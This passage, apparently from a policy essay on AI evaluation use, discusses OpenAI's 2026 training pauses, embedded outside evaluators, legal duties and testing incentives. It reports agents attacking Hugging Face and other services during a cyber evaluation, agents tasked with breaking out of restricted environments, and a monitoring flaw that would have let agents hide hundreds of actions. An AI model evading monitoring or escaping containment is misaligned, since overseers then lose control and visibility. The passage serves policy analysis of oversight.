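The response to Astra was much quicker than anything Weiss described. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had run the tests over the past few days and reached its conclusion "last night". It told the public the next day. OpenAI itself decided to slow the release, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the finding.

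OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra results as reasons for the August pause. According to the company's incident report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, about five weeks before OpenAI announced the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, run its own attacks on them and extend its monitoring.

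Accounts of the September incident differ on the date. The Press Trust of India put it on 20 September, and OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. If the incident happened on 20 September, the pause lasted at most 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training.

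The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the least documented case. Reuters reported it on 28 September, relying on *The Wall Street Journal*, and didn't say how long OpenAI had known about the test results. If the account is accurate, the shelving was a clear instrumental use of an evaluation, because a finding about behaviour stopped a product OpenAI had planned to sell within weeks.

Worrying findings don't always lead to the same response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The companies had different models and evidence, so both could have been right. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic's report had led to its decision or justified one it had already made.

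### Tests and incidents

Tests alone prompted two of OpenAI's five decisions in 2026, the ones on Astra in early August and on GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff use prompted the July pause, and an incident prompted the September pause. Both a test and an incident prompted the August pause. They are hard to separate because the agents' attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation of how well they could attack computers, and the attack was the most important finding.

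Reactions after GPT-4o's launch achieved within three days what testers had failed to achieve before it. Incidents have some advantages as evidence, since nobody has to argue that the conditions were realistic and an injured company or an angry public will press for a response, but they come too late to prevent the worst harms.

These cases can't show how often developers act on findings, because the public is more likely to hear about a finding that somebody used. Suppose that evaluators produce 100 findings that call for action, and companies act on 30 of them. If the public learns of 80 per cent of those 30 and 10 per cent of the other 70, it hears about 24 findings that led to action and 7 that didn't. Companies then appear to act on 77 per cent of findings, when the true figure is 30 per cent. The GPT-4o testers' warning became public because the launch went badly, and would probably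 have stayed inside the company if users hadn't noticed anything.

### Written answers to recommendations

Cousins and Leithwood's *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* (1986) grouped the influences on whether people use evaluation findings into features of the evaluation and features of the setting in which people make decisions. Evaluators can improve the evaluation themselves, but changing the setting usually requires a rule that other people have to follow.

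International development agencies require managers to answer each of an evaluator's recommendations in writing, in what is called a management response. Managers accept the recommendation, accept part of it or reject it, and give their reasons. For anything they accept, they name an action, a person or office responsible and a deadline, and somebody later checks whether they did it. The United Nations Development Programme publishes its responses and tracks the promised actions in a public database.

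Anthropic's reply to Apollo had some of these features, since the company published the advice and explained why it thought the final model was different. In a full management response, Anthropic would have gone further. It might have accepted the advice for the early version, named a manager to correct the fault, and kept the item open until Apollo had repeated its tests. Anthropic could still have released the model without the retest, but readers would have seen that the item was open at release.

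Managers can turn the procedure into a formality. Patton uses the term "compliance use" for cases where people go through an evaluation only because someone requires it. He describes a programme director facing a federal review who asked the evaluator only how to raise the score. A developer could accept every recommendation in vague terms and mark each one as complete with a one-sentence reply. The evaluator who made a recommendation should therefore decide when the developer has met it. This would also keep the two sides in contact after the report. The agencies in *An Evaluation Use Framework and Empirical Assessment* mostly lacked such contact.

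### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work within the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors two months later.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they discovered several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An outsider who could only send requests to a finished model would have had little chance of finding that one. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

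This is instrumental use, because the evaluators' findings went to engineers who could repair the fault. It is less clear that embedded evaluators could stop a release. They depend on the company for access, and people who work beside a team for months may become reluctant to embarrass it. Weiss noticed that the main users of an evaluation were usually outside the programme, either more senior officials or people running similar programmes elsewhere. An embedded evaluator should therefore have the right to report to the company's board and to a regulator, and other developers should hear about any weakness they might share.

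### Duties in law

The European Union has the strongest legal powers to act on an evaluation. Its AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, attack them to look for weaknesses, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

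With these powers, a government can be an intended user in Patton's sense, because it has a decision to make and can demand the evidence. The Act deals mainly with models that companies place on the European market. It is less suited to a research model that reaches the internet during training, which was the problem in September.

US states are adding their own requirements. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own rules, but the first audits will examine models several generations newer than Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for changes to California's frontier AI law, SB 53, that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. If legislators agree, an incident inside one company will have changed the rules for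 every developer the law covers, and legislators will have got the idea from an interested party, as Weiss would have expected.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that existing US laws already require government to evaluate what it does, so the country needs fewer new laws than people think. Federal agencies must measure their performance, gather evidence about their policies and check the quality of what they buy. The paper proposes applying these duties to AI systems continuously, through pilot tests, randomized trials and monitoring, with more evaluation where the risk is greater.

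They show the need for this with a law school that was about to license a new AI platform. The contract barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, although its staff included experts on AI governance. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency would have had firmer grounds for refusing the clause, because 2025 guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to make sure their contracts allow testing. The guidance also tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it, assess its likely effects, have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps in that assessment, and monitor the system afterwards.

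One advantage of the proposal is that agencies, as customers, can refuse to buy. Ho and colleagues name independence and resources as the main obstacles. An agency that has announced an AI project may not welcome an internal reviewer, and continuous trials take staff. The guidance is also easier to change than a statute. The 2025 version kept much of the previous administration's system but replaced its categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. These duties fall on agencies that use AI, so they would give the government no say over a developer's decision to train or release a model.

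### When consequences discourage testing

Some people worry that making findings binding will lead developers to test less thoroughly. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic over how staff judged results they already had, and a company can avoid that pressure by not running the test.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious fault, and a £200,000 test would catch 80 per cent of such faults. The test therefore has a 16 per cent chance of finding one. An undetected fault will eventually cost the developer £6 million, while repairing it before release costs £3 million. The test saves an average of £480,000 (16 per cent of the £3 million difference), which is more than it costs, so the developer should run it.

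Now suppose a new rule requires any developer that finds a serious fault to delay the release, at a total cost of £10 million. The developer is then £4 million worse off if it finds the fault than if it doesn't know about it. Including the price of the test, looking for faults now costs an average of £840,000 more than not looking. A developer that considers only its own losses will stop looking, so the rule will make the public less safe.

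Patton reports that when officials attach punishments to simple targets, people start to fake the numbers. Some American schools cheated on tests that could put them on probation, and a former New York police officer testified that colleagues planted drugs on people to meet monthly quotas. Patton also warns against "mechanistic use", in which a major decision follows automatically from a fixed score and nobody interprets the result. An if-then commitment comes close to this if it leaves no room for judgement.

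The objection is strongest when the developer decides what to test and the law applies only to what the developer finds. A law could instead require the test. In the example, a fine of more than £840,000 for skipping the test would be enough to make the developer run it. Making an undiscovered fault cost the developer more than £11.25 million would also work, because ignorance would then cost more than the delay. Outside testers also help, because the developer can't choose to remain ignorant of what they find.

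None of these measures guarantees a thorough search. A developer can put little effort into a required test, and an inspector may not notice poor elicitation. Regulators could therefore treat developers that report their own problems more leniently than those that hide them. The US aviation regulator, for example, generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations. An AI developer that reported a fault early might get a shorter delay or help with the repair, while one that concealed a fault would face the full penalty.

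OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is some evidence against the pessimistic view. It tested Astra and announced the result promptly, although the result meant it had to add burdensome safeguards. But OpenAI had written the rules that required them, and it could still sell a restricted version of the model. A developer that expected a regulator to ban the model's sale entirely would have a stronger reason not to test.
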